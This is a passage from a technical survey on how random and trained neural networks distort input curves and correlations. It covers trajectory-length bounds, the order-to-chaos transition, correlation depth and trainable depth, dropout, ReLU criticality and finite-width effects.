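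The experiments also included convolutional and residual networks, which the theorem does not cover. In convolutional networks with 768 inputs and 5 outputs, the average distortion was close to √(5/768), or about 0.08, and decreased slightly with depth. It also decreased modestly in residual networks whose blocks were scaled down in proportion to depth.

*Expected Gradients of Maxout Networks and Consequences to Parameter Initialization* (2023) extends the upper bounds to maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions. Wide maxout networks also have low expected distortion if their initialization keeps gradients stable. The bound does not rule out exponential growth for narrow networks.

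### From curves to volumes

The same method works for surfaces and higher-dimensional sets of inputs. For a d-dimensional set, where d is no larger than any layer's width, Hanin and colleagues show that the squared average and the variance of the volume distortion are both at most

(q/m)^d · exp(−(d(d − 1)/2) · S),

where S is the sum of 1/width over all hidden layers and the output layer. In the example above, S is 1.2. A two-dimensional patch of inputs therefore keeps at most about 55 percent of its area on average, and a five-dimensional block keeps at most about 0.25 percent of its volume.

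Volume shrinks much faster than length because it depends on several directions at once. Random layers stretch some directions and compress others, which flattens a set of inputs even when the average squared length stays the same. A curve through the inputs can therefore roughly keep its length while a solid block of inputs becomes nearly flat.

### Exponential growth with large weights

Lengths grow exponentially when the weights are larger than in He initialization. If we multiply all weights and biases in the example by 1.2, each of the 21 weight matrices stretches differences 1.2 times as much, so the average length is multiplied by 1.2^21, or about 46, and rises from 0.51 to about 23. Multiplying them by 0.8 reduces it to about 0.005. The biases don't affect this average. In general, each hidden layer of a wide ReLU network multiplies lengths by about σ_w/√2, so lengths grow exponentially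 with depth when σ_w² is above 2 and shrink exponentially when it is below 2.

In *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks*, Price and Tanner extended the growth results to sparse networks, in which each weight is zero with probability 1 − α. Their proof is simpler than the original and does not require normally distributed weights. Flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights switches the neuron between on and off but does not change the size of its response to a small difference in input. If the flipped values are as likely as the original ones, the average size of the response therefore does not depend on whether the neuron is on. Raghu and colleagues had to split the difference into two parts to handle this dependence, and the new proof avoids that step.

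If the nonzero weights are normal with variance σ_w²/n, the average length after L layers is at least (α·σ_w/√(2π))^L times the input length. At α = 1, this bound guarantees growth only when σ_w exceeds about 2.5. Price and Tanner also derived bounds for weights drawn from a uniform distribution and from a finite set of values. Their statement of Raghu and colleagues' theorem also omits the 2, but their own result does not depend on it.

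The table compares the lower bounds with the actual average for a dense, wide ReLU network at He initialization.

| Result | Factor per layer | Factor after 20 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, as published | at least 1.41 | at least 1,024 |
| Raghu and colleagues, corrected | at least 0.71 | at least 0.001 |
| Price and Tanner | at least 0.56 | at least 0.00001 |
| Actual average | about 1 | about 1 |

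Price and Tanner measured the growth by dividing a line between two MNIST images into 10,000 pieces and passing it through 100 random networks of width 784. At σ_w = 2, the length grew by a factor of about 1.5 per layer in dense networks and about 1 when half the weights were zero. This factor was approximately proportional to √α, whereas the bound is proportional to α. We would expect the √α scaling because keeping only a fraction α of the weights nonzero reduces their variance to α·σ_w²/n. The growth factor is then about σ_w·√(α/2), which equals 1 for σ_w = 2 and α = ½. The bound is lower because it also covers differences concentrated in a single neuron, which pass through a given connection only with probability α.

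Normal, uniform and discrete weights gave almost identical growth at the same variance and sparsity, so the effect of other initializations is easy to estimate. Price and Tanner note that PyTorch drew the weights of its fully connected layers uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n by default. These weights have variance 1/(3n), so each wide ReLU layer should multiply lengths by about 0.41, and ten layers should shrink them by a factor of almost 8,000.

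The missing factor does not affect the theorem for hard tanh networks. In simulations by Raghu and colleagues, trajectory length grew exponentially with depth at large weight scales, and it grew faster with larger weights.

### Length compared with region counts

In the example, multiplying all the weights by 1.2 makes the output curve 46 times longer, but by Hanin and Rolnick's scaling argument, it should leave the total number of regions about the same. Length is therefore more useful than the region count for detecting a bad weight scale. It is also closely related to the gradients used in training, because both depend on products of the same layer matrices. In a deep network, a very small or very large length distortion suggests that gradients will vanish or explode.

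Length is less useful for measuring how complicated a function is. A network without activation functions computes a single linear map, but with large enough weights it makes every curve exponentially longer as depth increases. Conversely, dividing the output of a sawtooth with 2^k pieces by 2^k reduces the total distance the output travels between x = 0 and x = 1 to 1, but keeps all the pieces.

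Two later studies use measures that do not depend on the scale of the output. One of them, *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits* (2026), applies Grassmannian length to echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal connections. Grassmannian length rescales the tangent of the network's curve to length 1 and measures how far this direction travels, so it captures how much the curve turns instead of how much it stretches. After ten time steps, it was substantially lower in the networks' regular and ordered phases than in their more complex ones, and it also depended on how the neurons were connected. In a ReLU network, the curve produced by a straight input line changes direction only at region boundaries, so Grassmannian length would weight each boundary by how sharply the curve turns there.

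*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures the length of the boundary in input space where a random network's output crosses a fixed level. As depth increases, this length can shrink toward zero, stay constant or grow without bound, depending on the activation function. For step functions, which jump from 0 to 1, the boundary is a fractal with infinite expected length, so numerical estimates keep growing as the resolution increases.

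Length distortion also does not measure how well a network separates different inputs. A network can preserve lengths almost perfectly while making those inputs harder to tell apart. For example, when a quarter circle of radius 1 passes through one very wide ReLU layer with He initialization and zero biases, its length stays at 1.57, but the distance between its endpoints falls from 1.41 to 1.17. The curve becomes more crumpled, and further layers bring its endpoints even closer together.

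## Trajectory length before and after training

The growth rates for trajectory length hold for random weights, but training changes the weights and can lengthen or shorten the trajectories. In their survey, Raghu and colleagues measured this effect in fully connected hard tanh networks learning MNIST. They moved the input along an arc between two digit images and recorded the trajectory's length at each hidden layer at different stages of training.

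Whether training lengthened or shortened the curves depended on the initial weight scale. Training shortened the curves at σ_w² = 16, which started long, and lengthened those at σ_w² = 3, which started shorter. The number of transitions changed in the same direction as length. Arcs between random points showed the same changes as arcs between digits, but more slowly. The exception was the first layer of the σ_w² = 16 network, where the curve grew longer.

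It is unclear at what initialization scale training switches from increasing trajectory length to decreasing it. An early version of the full paper by Raghu and colleagues also gives σ_w² = 3 for a network whose trajectory length fell during training. In the final version, trajectory length rose in two networks that started at σ_w² = 2, one trained on MNIST and a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10.

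### Expressivity against stability

Raghu and colleagues conclude that training trades expressivity against stability. If trajectory length grows exponentially with depth, a tiny change in the input can change the output completely, so training makes the network more stable. If the trajectories start out too short, the network may not be expressive enough to fit the labels, so training lengthens them.

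The results fit this account, but they also have a simpler explanation that needs no separate pressure toward stability. Training may just move the lengths toward whatever the task requires. If the two digits have different labels, the output must move from one class to the other, ideally only once. A network whose output moves back and forth along the arc has to shorten its path, and one that gives both digits nearly the same output has to lengthen it.

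Growing weights could also explain the increases. With the usual cross-entropy loss, making the outputs larger keeps reducing the loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling up all the weights lengthens the output curve without changing any predicted label or moving any region boundary, so the function is no more complicated. Raghu and colleagues found that the weight variance of their convolutional network increased in every layer during training.

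Weight growth cannot be the whole explanation, however. It doesn't account for the decrease at σ_w² = 16, and in a ReLU network without biases, uniform growth would lengthen arcs between digits and arcs between random points by the same factor. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) defines two measures that could help separate these effects: the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the output responds to input changes within a linear region, and the number of transitions between regions along a path. Uniform weight growth in a bias-free ReLU network raises the Jacobian norm but leaves the number of transitions unchanged.

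### The remaining-depth claim

Raghu and colleagues also used trajectory growth to argue that changing the weights of a lower layer, one closer to the input, should affect the output more than changing those of a higher layer. If each layer amplifies small differences, a change at layer l grows exponentially with the number of layers after it, which they call the remaining depth.

They tested this in two ways. In the first experiment, they trained a single layer of a fully connected hard tanh network (width 100, σ_w² = 1) on MNIST and left the others at their random starting values. They excluded the first hidden layer so that every layer they trained had the same number of parameters. Training a lower layer gave higher accuracy. A fully connected network of width 200 mostly showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, though its test accuracy stayed low.

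The second experiment added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a convolutional network already trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of size 0.25 reduced accuracy by about 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by only about 2 when added to the fifth.

Both results support the claim that lower layers matter more, but they are weaker evidence that amplification is the reason. In wide random ReLU networks, small differences grow on average only when σ_w² is above 2. So at He initialization, where σ_w² is 2, a change at a low layer has on average no larger effect on the output than an equally large change at a high layer.

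Even at larger weight scales, amplification may not give the lower layers of a ReLU network more influence on the output. With equal widths and no biases, the signal grows by the same factor per layer as differences in the signal do. A small change to the weights of a low layer passes through more layers, but an equally large change higher up acts on a larger signal. These effects cancel, so random weight changes of the same size have the same average effect on the output, whichever layer they are made in. The argument for remaining depth works better for hard tanh networks with large weights, because hard tanh keeps the signal from growing.

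The first experiment used hard tanh, but not large weights. At σ_w² = 1 and width 100, Raghu and colleagues' upper bound limits average growth to about 0.5 percent per layer, so the frozen layers could not have amplified a typical change by much. Training might have found unusual changes that the frozen layers do amplify. Alternatively, a high layer may receive a worse signal because several random layers before it have made different digits harder to tell apart, while a low layer receives something close to the original image.

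Amplification is more plausible in the noise experiment, because training can push a network into the growth regime. The CIFAR-10 network in which Raghu and colleagues tracked length started at σ_w² = 2 without exponential growth. After training, length grew exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers, which summarize neighboring values, and at the last fully connected layer. (Hanin and colleagues' results on average length apply only at initialization, and Hanin and colleagues say that they may not hold after training.)

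The size of the accuracy loss still doesn't measure amplification. Accuracy on ten classes cannot fall much below 10 percent, so a loss of 70 points probably means the network was close to guessing. Noise of size 0.25 may also be large compared with one layer's weights and small compared with another's. Scaling the noise to each layer's weights and measuring the change in the output directly would be more informative.

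### Resetting trained layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested the importance of layers differently, by training a whole network, resetting one layer to its starting weights, and measuring accuracy without further training. In a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, resetting the first layer greatly reduced accuracy on MNIST, but resetting any other layer made little difference. The higher layers still needed their particular starting weights, since replacing any layer's weights with newly drawn random ones reduced accuracy to chance.

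This supports the view that the first layer is especially important, but not that a layer's importance gradually increases with the number of layers after it. Zhang and colleagues found that the damage dropped sharply after the first layer, whereas if amplification were responsible, it should decrease step by step from the first layer to the last. They make a similar argument against the idea that lower layers matter because they receive larger gradients. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not explain its importance either.

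The pattern also depends on the network and the task. Higher layers mattered more in narrow networks, and layers differed less in importance on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In VGG convolutional networks, more layers were important, but they were still the lower ones. In residual networks, the important layers were spread throughout the network. A layer that seems unimportant on its own may also matter in combination with others. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, resetting all the layers above the first at once clearly reduced accuracy, although resetting about half the layers in an alternating pattern did little harm.

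### Batch normalization and trajectory regularization

If long trajectories make a trained network unstable, shortening them might help. Raghu and colleagues first tried adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. They tested it in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with σ_w² = 2. At the start of training, the normalization layers behaved erratically because they were dividing by variances close to zero, but within a few hundred steps they were shortening the trajectories.

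Raghu and colleagues then replaced each batch normalization layer with a "trajectory regularization" layer, which penalizes length directly. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations that a batch of examples produces, and connect neighboring examples in the batch with straight lines.
2. Add up the lengths of these lines and divide the total by the original length.
3. Multiply the result by λ, a number that the network learns, and by a small constant such as 0.01. Add this to the classification loss.
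4. Multiply the layer's outgoing activations by λ.

The new layers gave about the same accuracy as batch normalization, and both did considerably better than the network without either. Trajectory regularization took slightly longer to train, but it has the advantage of performing the same calculation during training and testing, whereas batch normalization normally uses the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards.

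The two methods may perform similarly because both control the scale of the signal, regardless of how they affect the length of a smooth curve between two inputs. This comparison therefore does not show that batch normalization works by shortening trajectories. The order of examples in a batch is usually random, so the length in step 2 is essentially the average distance between two examples multiplied by the number of lines. The average squared distance between two random examples is twice the total variance of the activations, which is what batch normalization controls.

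A method that controls only scale, such as a learned multiplier without the length penalty, would have been a useful comparison. The test also covered only one convolutional network on one dataset, so it provides little evidence about fully connected networks or about whether the penalty makes deeper networks trainable. No one seems to have published a replication.

Batch normalization has other effects that could explain its benefits. In *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) analyzed a small network block and found that batch normalization acts as implicit regularization and allows training to converge at larger learning rates.

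### Training only some layers or neurons

More recent work on partial training mostly aims to save computation. According to *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), early layers often learn basic features quickly and no longer need continuous updates, so they can be frozen partway through training. This fits Raghu and colleagues' results, since an important layer can still finish learning early. *Learn&Drop* (2026) compares freezing layers with temporarily removing them in convolutional networks. Both methods changed accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percent, and the effect was generally larger in deeper networks.

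Freezing layers at the start of training tests more directly which ones matter. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) does this with small transformers. In a two-layer model, freezing the output layer for the first 1,000 steps delayed learning of addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. This is the opposite of what the remaining-depth claim implies. But in a rerun with a different random seed, freezing either layer caused a delay, and in a six-layer model there was no consistent difference between freezing at the input end and at the output end.

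Zhang and colleagues froze most blocks of residual networks at their random starting values throughout training, and compared this with removing them. On CIFAR-10, a 152-layer network had an error rate of 8.5 percent with full training and 9.2 percent with the blocks either frozen or removed. On ImageNet, the same architecture's error rate was 31.7 percent with full training, 35.8 percent with the blocks frozen and 41.5 percent with them removed, so the random blocks were useful. In a 50-layer network, however, freezing the blocks was worse than removing them (44.4 against 41.5 percent).

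He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, studied fully connected networks in which the same proportion P of neurons in every hidden layer is trainable. The other neurons keep their random incoming weights, and the output layer is fully trainable. For one hidden layer, they proved an upper bound on the squared error that is proportional to

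(P/κ_1 + (1 − P)/κ_0)^(−α),

where κ_1 and κ_0 measure how poorly the trainable and fixed neurons match the target functions. In one example with five inputs and poorly matched random neurons, κ_1 is 1, κ_0 is about 68 and α is 1.75. Each trainable neuron then counts as much as 68 fixed ones, and making just 4.1 percent of the neurons trainable achieves 90 percent of the possible reduction in the bound. The proof assumes well-chosen weights for the trainable neurons, and gradient descent may not find them.

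Their experiments with up to 14 hidden layers often showed a similar pattern of large early gains followed by diminishing returns. The percentages can be misleading. For a rapidly oscillating target, a tanh network with four hidden layers achieved 96 percent of the possible error reduction when one eighth of its neurons were trainable, but its remaining error was about 85 times that of the fully trained network. The fixed neurons also contributed. On an easier target, adding 224 fixed neurons to each of five hidden layers with 32 trainable neurons reduced the error by 94 percent. Part of this improvement may come from the extra trainable weights, because each trainable neuron then receives more inputs.

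These experiments do not test remaining depth, because the proportion of trainable neurons is the same in every layer. But He, Lao and colleagues also constructed an example in which a low layer has a large influence without amplification. Four trainable neurons in the first layer compute |x₂| and |x₃|, and each value feeds 20 fixed neurons in the second layer, which together approximate its square. The upper bound on the error is about 2 percent of the bound for a network with a single hidden layer and the same numbers of trainable and fixed neurons. The four neurons have this much influence because 40 later neurons reuse their output. Similar reuse may have helped the lower layers in Raghu and colleagues' single-layer experiment, where the frozen layers barely amplified anything.

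## Correlation between inputs and the depth at which training fails

The correlation between the signals that two inputs produce directly measures whether a network still distinguishes the inputs. Trajectory length does not show this, because a curve can keep its length while its endpoints move closer together. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived how the correlation changes from layer to layer in wide random networks. Schoenholz and colleagues then used it to predict the depth at which training fails.

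### Signal size and correlation

Write q_l for the mean square of the pre-activations z_l across the neurons of layer l. For given activations h_{l−1}, each entry of z_l is a sum of independent normal terms. It is therefore normal, with mean 0 and a variance of σ_w² times the mean square of h_{l−1}, plus σ_b². In a very wide layer, the average over neurons equals the average over a normal variable Z with mean 0 and variance 1, so

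q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} · Z)²] + σ_b².

For ReLU without biases, this is the recursion behind He initialization. For tanh, q_l settles at a fixed value q*, often within about four layers.

Two inputs a and b pass through the same weights, so their pre-activations are related. Their correlation c_l is the average product of the two pre-activations, divided by the square root of q_l(a) · q_l(b). It is the cosine of the angle between the two signals: 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The same reasoning as before gives the average product, and once both signals have reached size q*,

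c_l = (σ_w² · E[φ(u_a)φ(u_b)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u_a and u_b are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_{l−1}. The biases raise the correlation because they add the same amounts to both signals.

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. The slope of the recursion at c = 1 determines what happens to nearly identical inputs:

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · Z)²].

The squared distance between the two signals is 2q*(1 − c) per neuron, and each layer multiplies a small gap 1 − c by χ₁. So each layer multiplies the squared distance between neighboring inputs by χ₁ on average, and trajectory length by √χ₁.

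### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

In the ordered phase, where χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs merge as they pass through the layers, and a deep enough network gives almost the same output for every input. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation falls to a limit c*, which does not depend on how similar they were at the start. The settings with χ₁ = 1 form the boundary between the phases, called the "edge of chaos".

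These averages require numerical integration for tanh but have exact formulas for the error function erf, a similar S-shaped curve. For erf, E[φ(u_a)φ(u_b)] is (2/π)·arcsin(2qc/(1 + 2q)), and χ₁ is (4/π)·σ_w²/√(1 + 4q*). The table gives the results for σ_b² = 0.09.

| σ_w² | q* | χ₁ | Limit of the correlation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1 | Ordered |
| 1.40 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1 | Ordered |
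| 1.52 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1 | Boundary |
| 3.00 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 0.30 | Chaotic |

The threshold χ₁ = 1 also determines which weight scales make trajectory lengths grow exponentially in wide hard tanh networks, which the bounds on trajectory length did not fully determine. Without biases, χ₁ is above 1 whenever σ_w is above 1, so lengths grow exponentially for every such σ_w. With biases, σ_w must be larger before growth becomes exponential.

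A gradient passing backward through a layer is multiplied by the same weights and slopes as a small difference passing forward, so its mean square also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. Schoenholz and colleagues derive this by treating the backward weights as independent of the forward ones, which is an approximation. With χ₁ = 0.9, a hundred layers shrink the mean squared gradient by a factor of about 38,000. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

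### Chaos and curvature

Poole and colleagues connect chaos to expressivity by moving the input around a circle and measuring the Grassmannian length of the resulting curve at each layer. This length is the total amount the curve turns, regardless of how much it stretches, so a circle of any size has a Grassmannian length of one full turn.

Let T_l be this total in full turns, s_l the squared speed of the curve per neuron, and χ₂ = σ_w² · E[φ″(√q* · Z)²], which measures how strongly the activation function itself bends. Their recursions for length and curvature then combine into

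T_l² = T_{l−1}² + 3(χ₂/χ₁) · s_{l−1},  s_l = χ₁ · s_{l−1},

starting from T_1 = 1 and s_1 = q*. Each layer adds some turning, in proportion to the squared speed of the curve that enters it.

In the ordered phase, the curve shrinks so fast that its total turning stays bounded. For the erf network with σ_w² = 1, the total never exceeds about 2.1 turns at any depth. At the boundary, the turning grows as the square root of depth and reaches 4 turns after ten more layers. At σ_w² = 3, the turning grows exponentially, and ten more layers produce about 15 turns. Simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed closely with the recursions.

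No choice of weights gives a shallow network comparable growth in curve length. Suppose the activation function is non-decreasing with outputs in a range of width R, and the input curve reverses direction at most s times along any line. Poole and colleagues prove that the curve in a single hidden layer of n neurons has length at most n(1 + s)R. They also regressed a rapidly varying random function on the outputs of random networks. Deeper networks fitted it better, while widening a one-layer network to 10,000 neurons did not reduce the error at high frequencies.

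This result concerns F_init, the functions that random weights typically produce. High complexity in these functions conflicts with trainability because gradients explode at the same weight scales where complexity grows exponentially with depth. At the boundary, where gradients are stable, a random network's complexity grows much more slowly.

### Correlation depth and the factor of six

Near its limit c*, the correlation approaches exponentially. If we write c_l = c* + ε_l and keep only terms proportional to ε_l, the recursion becomes

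ε_{l+1} = s* · ε_l,  with s* = σ_w² · E[φ′(u_a)φ′(u_b)],

where u_a and u_b now have correlation c*. The gap is therefore proportional to e^(−l/ξ_c), with

ξ_c = −1/ln(s*).

This is the correlation depth ξ_c, the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase c* = 1, so s* equals χ₁. A χ₁ of 0.9 gives a ξ_c of about 9.5 layers, and a χ₁ of 0.99 gives about 100. At the boundary, ξ_c is infinite. For the erf networks in the table, ξ_c is 4.7 layers at σ_w² = 1, 26 at 1.4 and 6.2 at 3.

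Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that a network can train only if information about its inputs reaches the output and information about the gradients reaches the first layers. Both depend on ξ_c, because the covariance between the gradients for two inputs decays over the same depth. If that covariance vanishes, training on one example does little to improve the network's performance on similar ones.

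"Deep Information Propagation" tested the idea on tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, σ_w² between 1 and 4, and σ_b² = 0.05. The networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, and on MNIST also with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Training succeeded when the depth was below about 6ξ_c. This limit looked much the same across datasets and optimizers, and for MNIST runs of 200 and 14,000 steps. By this rule, the erf network with σ_w² = 1 should train up to about 28 layers, and the one with σ_w² = 1.4 up to about 157.

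The shape of the trainable region is strong evidence for the theory, since the formula for ξ_c does not depend on the data or the training method. The factor of six is weaker evidence, because Schoenholz and colleagues found it by drawing curves for ξ_c to 6ξ_c over a map of training accuracy and had no explanation for it. Over 6ξ_c layers, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 400, which leaves it small but far from zero in computer arithmetic.

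The rule covers both vanishing and exploding gradients, but the result depends more on the learning rate when gradients explode. The experiments used one learning rate for all weight scales at a given depth, so some chaotic networks might have been trainable at a much lower rate, as Xiao and colleagues found for very wide networks.

### What dropout adds

Dropout is a regularization method that switches off random neurons at each training step and scales up the others to compensate. If each neuron stays on with probability p, this scaling raises the effective weight variance for a single input from σ_w² to σ_w²/p. The average product of two inputs' signals does not rise, because each input gets its own random selection of neurons. The signals therefore diverge even when the two inputs are identical, so a correlation of c = 1 is no longer a fixed point.

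Because of this, the correlation depth is finite at every weight scale. In the erf example with p = 0.99 and σ_w² chosen to put the effective variance at the old boundary, two copies of one input end up with a correlation of only 0.82. The correlation depth ξ_c falls from infinity to about 12 layers, so 6ξ_c is about 70 layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks on MNIST with 1, 2 and 6 percent dropout. Even 1 percent dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and 6ξ_c again predicted the trainable region well.

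The dropout experiment is the best evidence that correlations affect trainability independently of gradient size. Without dropout, the correlation depth equals the depth over which gradients vanish in the ordered phase, so the original tests could not fully separate the two explanations. With dropout, gradient size can stay stable near the old boundary while the correlations between inputs and between gradients are lost. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks should still have trained there, but they did not.

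### ReLU networks

The theory above assumes that q settles at a fixed value, but for ReLU it often doesn't. For ReLU, χ₁ is σ_w²/2, and even at σ_w² = 2 the signal size stays constant only if there are no biases and otherwise grows steadily with depth. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) therefore finds that the boundary for ReLU is the single point σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, which is He initialization.

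At this point, the correlation recursion has an exact form:

c_l = (1/π)·[c_{l−1} · arcsin(c_{l−1}) + √(1 − c_{l−1}²)] + c_{l−1}/2.

Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.60 after three, 0.87 after ten and about 0.996 after a hundred. Near c = 1, each layer reduces the gap 1 − c by about 0.30·(1 − c)^(3/2), and solving this gives

1 − c_l ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l².

Inputs to a ReLU network still merge when the correlation depth is infinite, but as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

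With smooth activation functions such as tanh, the differences shrink more slowly at the boundary, in proportion to 1/l. After 200 layers, the gap is about 0.001 for ReLU, compared with 0.02 for tanh with σ_b² = 0.09. Hayou and colleagues tested whether this matters by training networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST. ELU is a smoother version of ReLU that replaces negative values t with e^t − 1. The table shows test accuracy in percent, where guessing would get about 10.

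| Activation function | Boundary, 10 epochs | Boundary, 100 epochs | Boundary with batch normalization, 100 epochs | Ordered phase, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 10.1 |
| ELU | 96.1 | 97.6 | 93.4 | 10.1 |
| tanh | 89.8 | 97.2 | 10.7 | 10.0 |

All three networks learned at the boundary and failed in the ordered phase, and those with smooth activation functions learned faster than the ReLU network. The difference in learning speed is consistent with the difference in how quickly the inputs merge, but changing the activation function also affects training in many other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

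For ReLU, the correlation is also a poor indicator of the weight scale. Without biases, σ_w multiplies both signals equally and cancels out of the correlation, so the recursion above holds at every σ_w. Correlations are therefore the same whether the signal vanishes, explodes or keeps its size under He initialization. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Bias Meets Trainability* that with biases the correlation still always tends to 1, exponentially when σ_w² is below 2 and as a power of depth when it is above 2. They note that earlier work had overlooked this. Distinguishing the phases of a ReLU network requires measuring the size of the signal or the gradients.

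Dropout changes the picture again. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, show that a ReLU network with dropout keeps its signal size constant if σ_w² = 2p. At p = 0.5, this gives the older Xavier initialization, which may help to explain why that combination worked well in practice. The correlation recursion is then the one above multiplied by p, and

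ξ_c = −1/ln[(p/π)·(arcsin(c*) + π/2)].

At p = 0.5, the correlation settles at about 0.22 and ξ_c is only 0.8 layers, so 6ξ_c is about five layers. The formula assumes that the correlation converges exponentially, which is wrong for ReLU without noise. In simulations, the formula was least accurate at very low noise and fitted well at typical dropout rates.

Pretorius and colleagues trained ReLU networks with different depths and dropout rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The depth at which the loss became poor matched the line 6ξ_c more closely for validation loss than for training loss. So for noisy ReLU networks, the rule seems to predict generalization better than trainability.

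### Finite width

The recursions are exact only for infinitely wide layers, where the sum of 1/width over the layers is zero, so they do not account for why the time a ReLU network needs to start training depends on that sum. Hanin and Rolnick conclude from this dependence that width should grow roughly in proportion to depth.

They also suggest why fluctuations in signal size harm training. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation that enters it. If activations vary greatly between layers, some layers hardly move from their random starting values, while others receive updates so large that they in effect become random again. Their experiments do not test this conjecture separately.

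Finite width also changes the correlations. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, compare merging inputs to physical systems that can enter a state but never leave it. Once two signals are identical at one layer, they are identical at all later ones. For smooth activation functions at the boundary, they describe the gap ρ = 1 − c by

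dρ/dl = −(μ/n)·ρ − κ·ρ²,

where κ follows from the activation function and the point on the boundary, and μ comes from fitting simulations. In an infinitely wide network, only the second term remains, and the gap falls as 1/(κl). At width n, the first term takes over after about n/μ layers, and the inputs then merge exponentially, as in the ordered phase. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.09, μ is about 0.66, so this happens after about 450 layers at width 300 but after only about 75 at width 50.

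In these simulations, very narrow tanh networks have no chaotic phase, because nearby inputs merge at every weight scale. At width 50, however, the rate at which neighboring inputs separate or merge is already close to the theoretical value. The boundary of the chaotic phase is therefore a useful guide for networks of ordinary width, as long as they are not much deeper than they are wide.

### Is the boundary necessary or sufficient?

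A network of limited depth does not need to start exactly at the boundary. According to the 6ξ_c rule, an ordered network needs a χ₁ of at least about 0.89 if it has 50 layers and at least about 0.98 if it has 300. The acceptable range narrows with depth, and only a plain network of unlimited depth has to start at χ₁ = 1. Even that network can reduce its training error from a start on the chaotic side if the learning rate can be extremely small, but it then fails on new data.

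Nor is starting at the boundary sufficient. For smooth activation functions, the boundary is a whole curve of settings, and Tamai and colleagues argue that the best point on it depends on depth. What matters is the product κL, where

κ = q* · E[φ″(√q* · Z)²] / (2 · E[φ′(√q* · Z)²]).

If κL is too small, the network hardly separates its inputs during training and learns slowly, as if it were in the ordered phase. If κL is too large, the network treats all pairs of different inputs almost alike, so its predictions for new inputs barely depend on the input, as in the chaotic phase. They conclude that tuning to the boundary is "necessary but insufficient" for the best generalization. Their argument relies on the neural tangent kernel of very wide networks, which a later section covers, and the allowed range of κL spans a factor of at least 100.

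Hayou and colleagues had reached a more specific rule by another route. They recommend choosing σ_b so that κL ≈ 1, where L is the depth. Smaller biases reduce κ, so deeper networks need smaller biases. For tanh networks on MNIST, a search over many values of σ_b found the best test accuracy at 0.080 for 30 layers and 0.020 for 200 layers. The rule gives 0.071 and 0.022. The agreement is good, but the search covered only one activation function and one easy dataset.

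The same reasoning applies to leaky ReLU, where a larger slope for negative values reduces κ. Tamai and colleagues calculate that a slope of 0.01 changes κ by only 2 percent, while a slope of 0.27 halves it. They suggest this may be why a very small leak rarely makes much difference in practice.

### Initial class bias

Before training, a classifier's output layer has no information about the labels, so one might expect it to spread its guesses evenly over the classes. Bassi and colleagues show that networks at the boundary do the opposite. They hold the weights fixed and look at the distribution of each neuron's pre-activation over the whole dataset. Let γ be the variance of these distributions' centers, taken over random initializations, divided by the variance around each center. For unrelated random inputs of equal size in a very wide network, they prove that

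c = γ/(1 + γ).

When the signals from different inputs are highly correlated, each output neuron gives nearly the same value for all of them, so the network assigns almost every input to the class whose neuron has the highest center. With two classes, a correlation of 0.5 gives γ = 1, and the share of inputs assigned to the first class is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, γ is 9, and about 58 percent of random networks put more than 95 percent of the inputs in one class. At 0.99, about 87 percent do.

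The correlation tends to 1 in the ordered phase and at the boundary, so deep networks start out strongly biased in both. Training removes this bias quickly at the boundary, but vanishing gradients preserve it in the ordered phase. Bassi and colleagues trained tanh networks on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST. The networks at the boundary started with the largest bias and learned fastest, while the unbiased networks, which were in the chaotic phase, performed poorly.

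The initial bias is therefore not a new predictor of trainability, because it contains the same information as the correlation. A high bias occurs both in networks that train well and in networks that do not train at all. The bias matters more for short test runs, since a run that ends before training has removed it may make a setting look better or worse depending on which class the network initially favored. In chaotic ReLU networks, the gradients for the favored class can be numerically zero while those for other classes explode, so averaging over all classes can hide the problem.

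### Reconstructing the input

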